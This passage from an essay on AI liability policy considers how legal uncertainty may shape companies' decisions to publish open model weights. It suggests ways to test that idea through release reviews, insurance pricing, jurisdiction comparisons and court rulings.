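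The threat of a ban can give developers a reason to release a model sooner, whereas fear of a negligence claim under a vague duty of care does not. No government can recall copies published before a ban takes effect. China's draft export controls create a similar incentive, since they would not apply to technology that is already public.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Internal release reviews would be the most direct evidence. Researchers could look for models that passed safety tests and had the business side's support, but that the company kept private after its lawyers objected. Many such cases would suggest that legal doubt strongly affects release decisions. Patience reports that Meta has announced an independent board structure to govern model releases, and the board's records could be useful. But American companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice confidential,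 even in a lawsuit, so the most revealing documents may never become public.

Annual reports would be less informative. Listed companies in the United States must tell investors about significant risks, and their lawyers tend to describe those risks broadly. A warning that an open model might lead to lawsuits would not show that the company had changed any decision. A disclosure that the company had cancelled a particular release for fear of lawsuits would be stronger evidence.

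Researchers could estimate the price of legal risk by comparing an insurer's quotes for the same model with hosted access and with published weights. If publishing added $1 million to the premium of a company that earned billions from hosting, legal risk would hardly explain its decision to keep the weights private. The same increase might stop a nonprofit from publishing. To separate legal doubt from expected losses, researchers would also need to know how much the insurer expected to pay out. A premium far above that amount could include a charge for uncertainty, but it could also reflect weak competition between insurers.

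Comparing jurisdictions is harder for open models than for hosted ones because a developer cannot keep published weights out of one place, such as California. A licence can exclude a country, but people there can still obtain a copy. A host can block users in one country, as Meta could have done if it had offered its multimodal model only through its own servers. It would be more useful to compare developers with similar revenue and models but with assets in different countries, since those assets affect how much a victim could collect.

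An appeal court ruling could eventually provide better evidence. If the court confirmed that publishers owe a duty to the victims of misuse and explained which tests of a model would satisfy it, doubt would fall but publishers could still be liable. If they then released more models, uncertainty had probably been holding them back. A ruling that they owe no duty would be less useful as evidence, because it would reduce liability as well as doubt.
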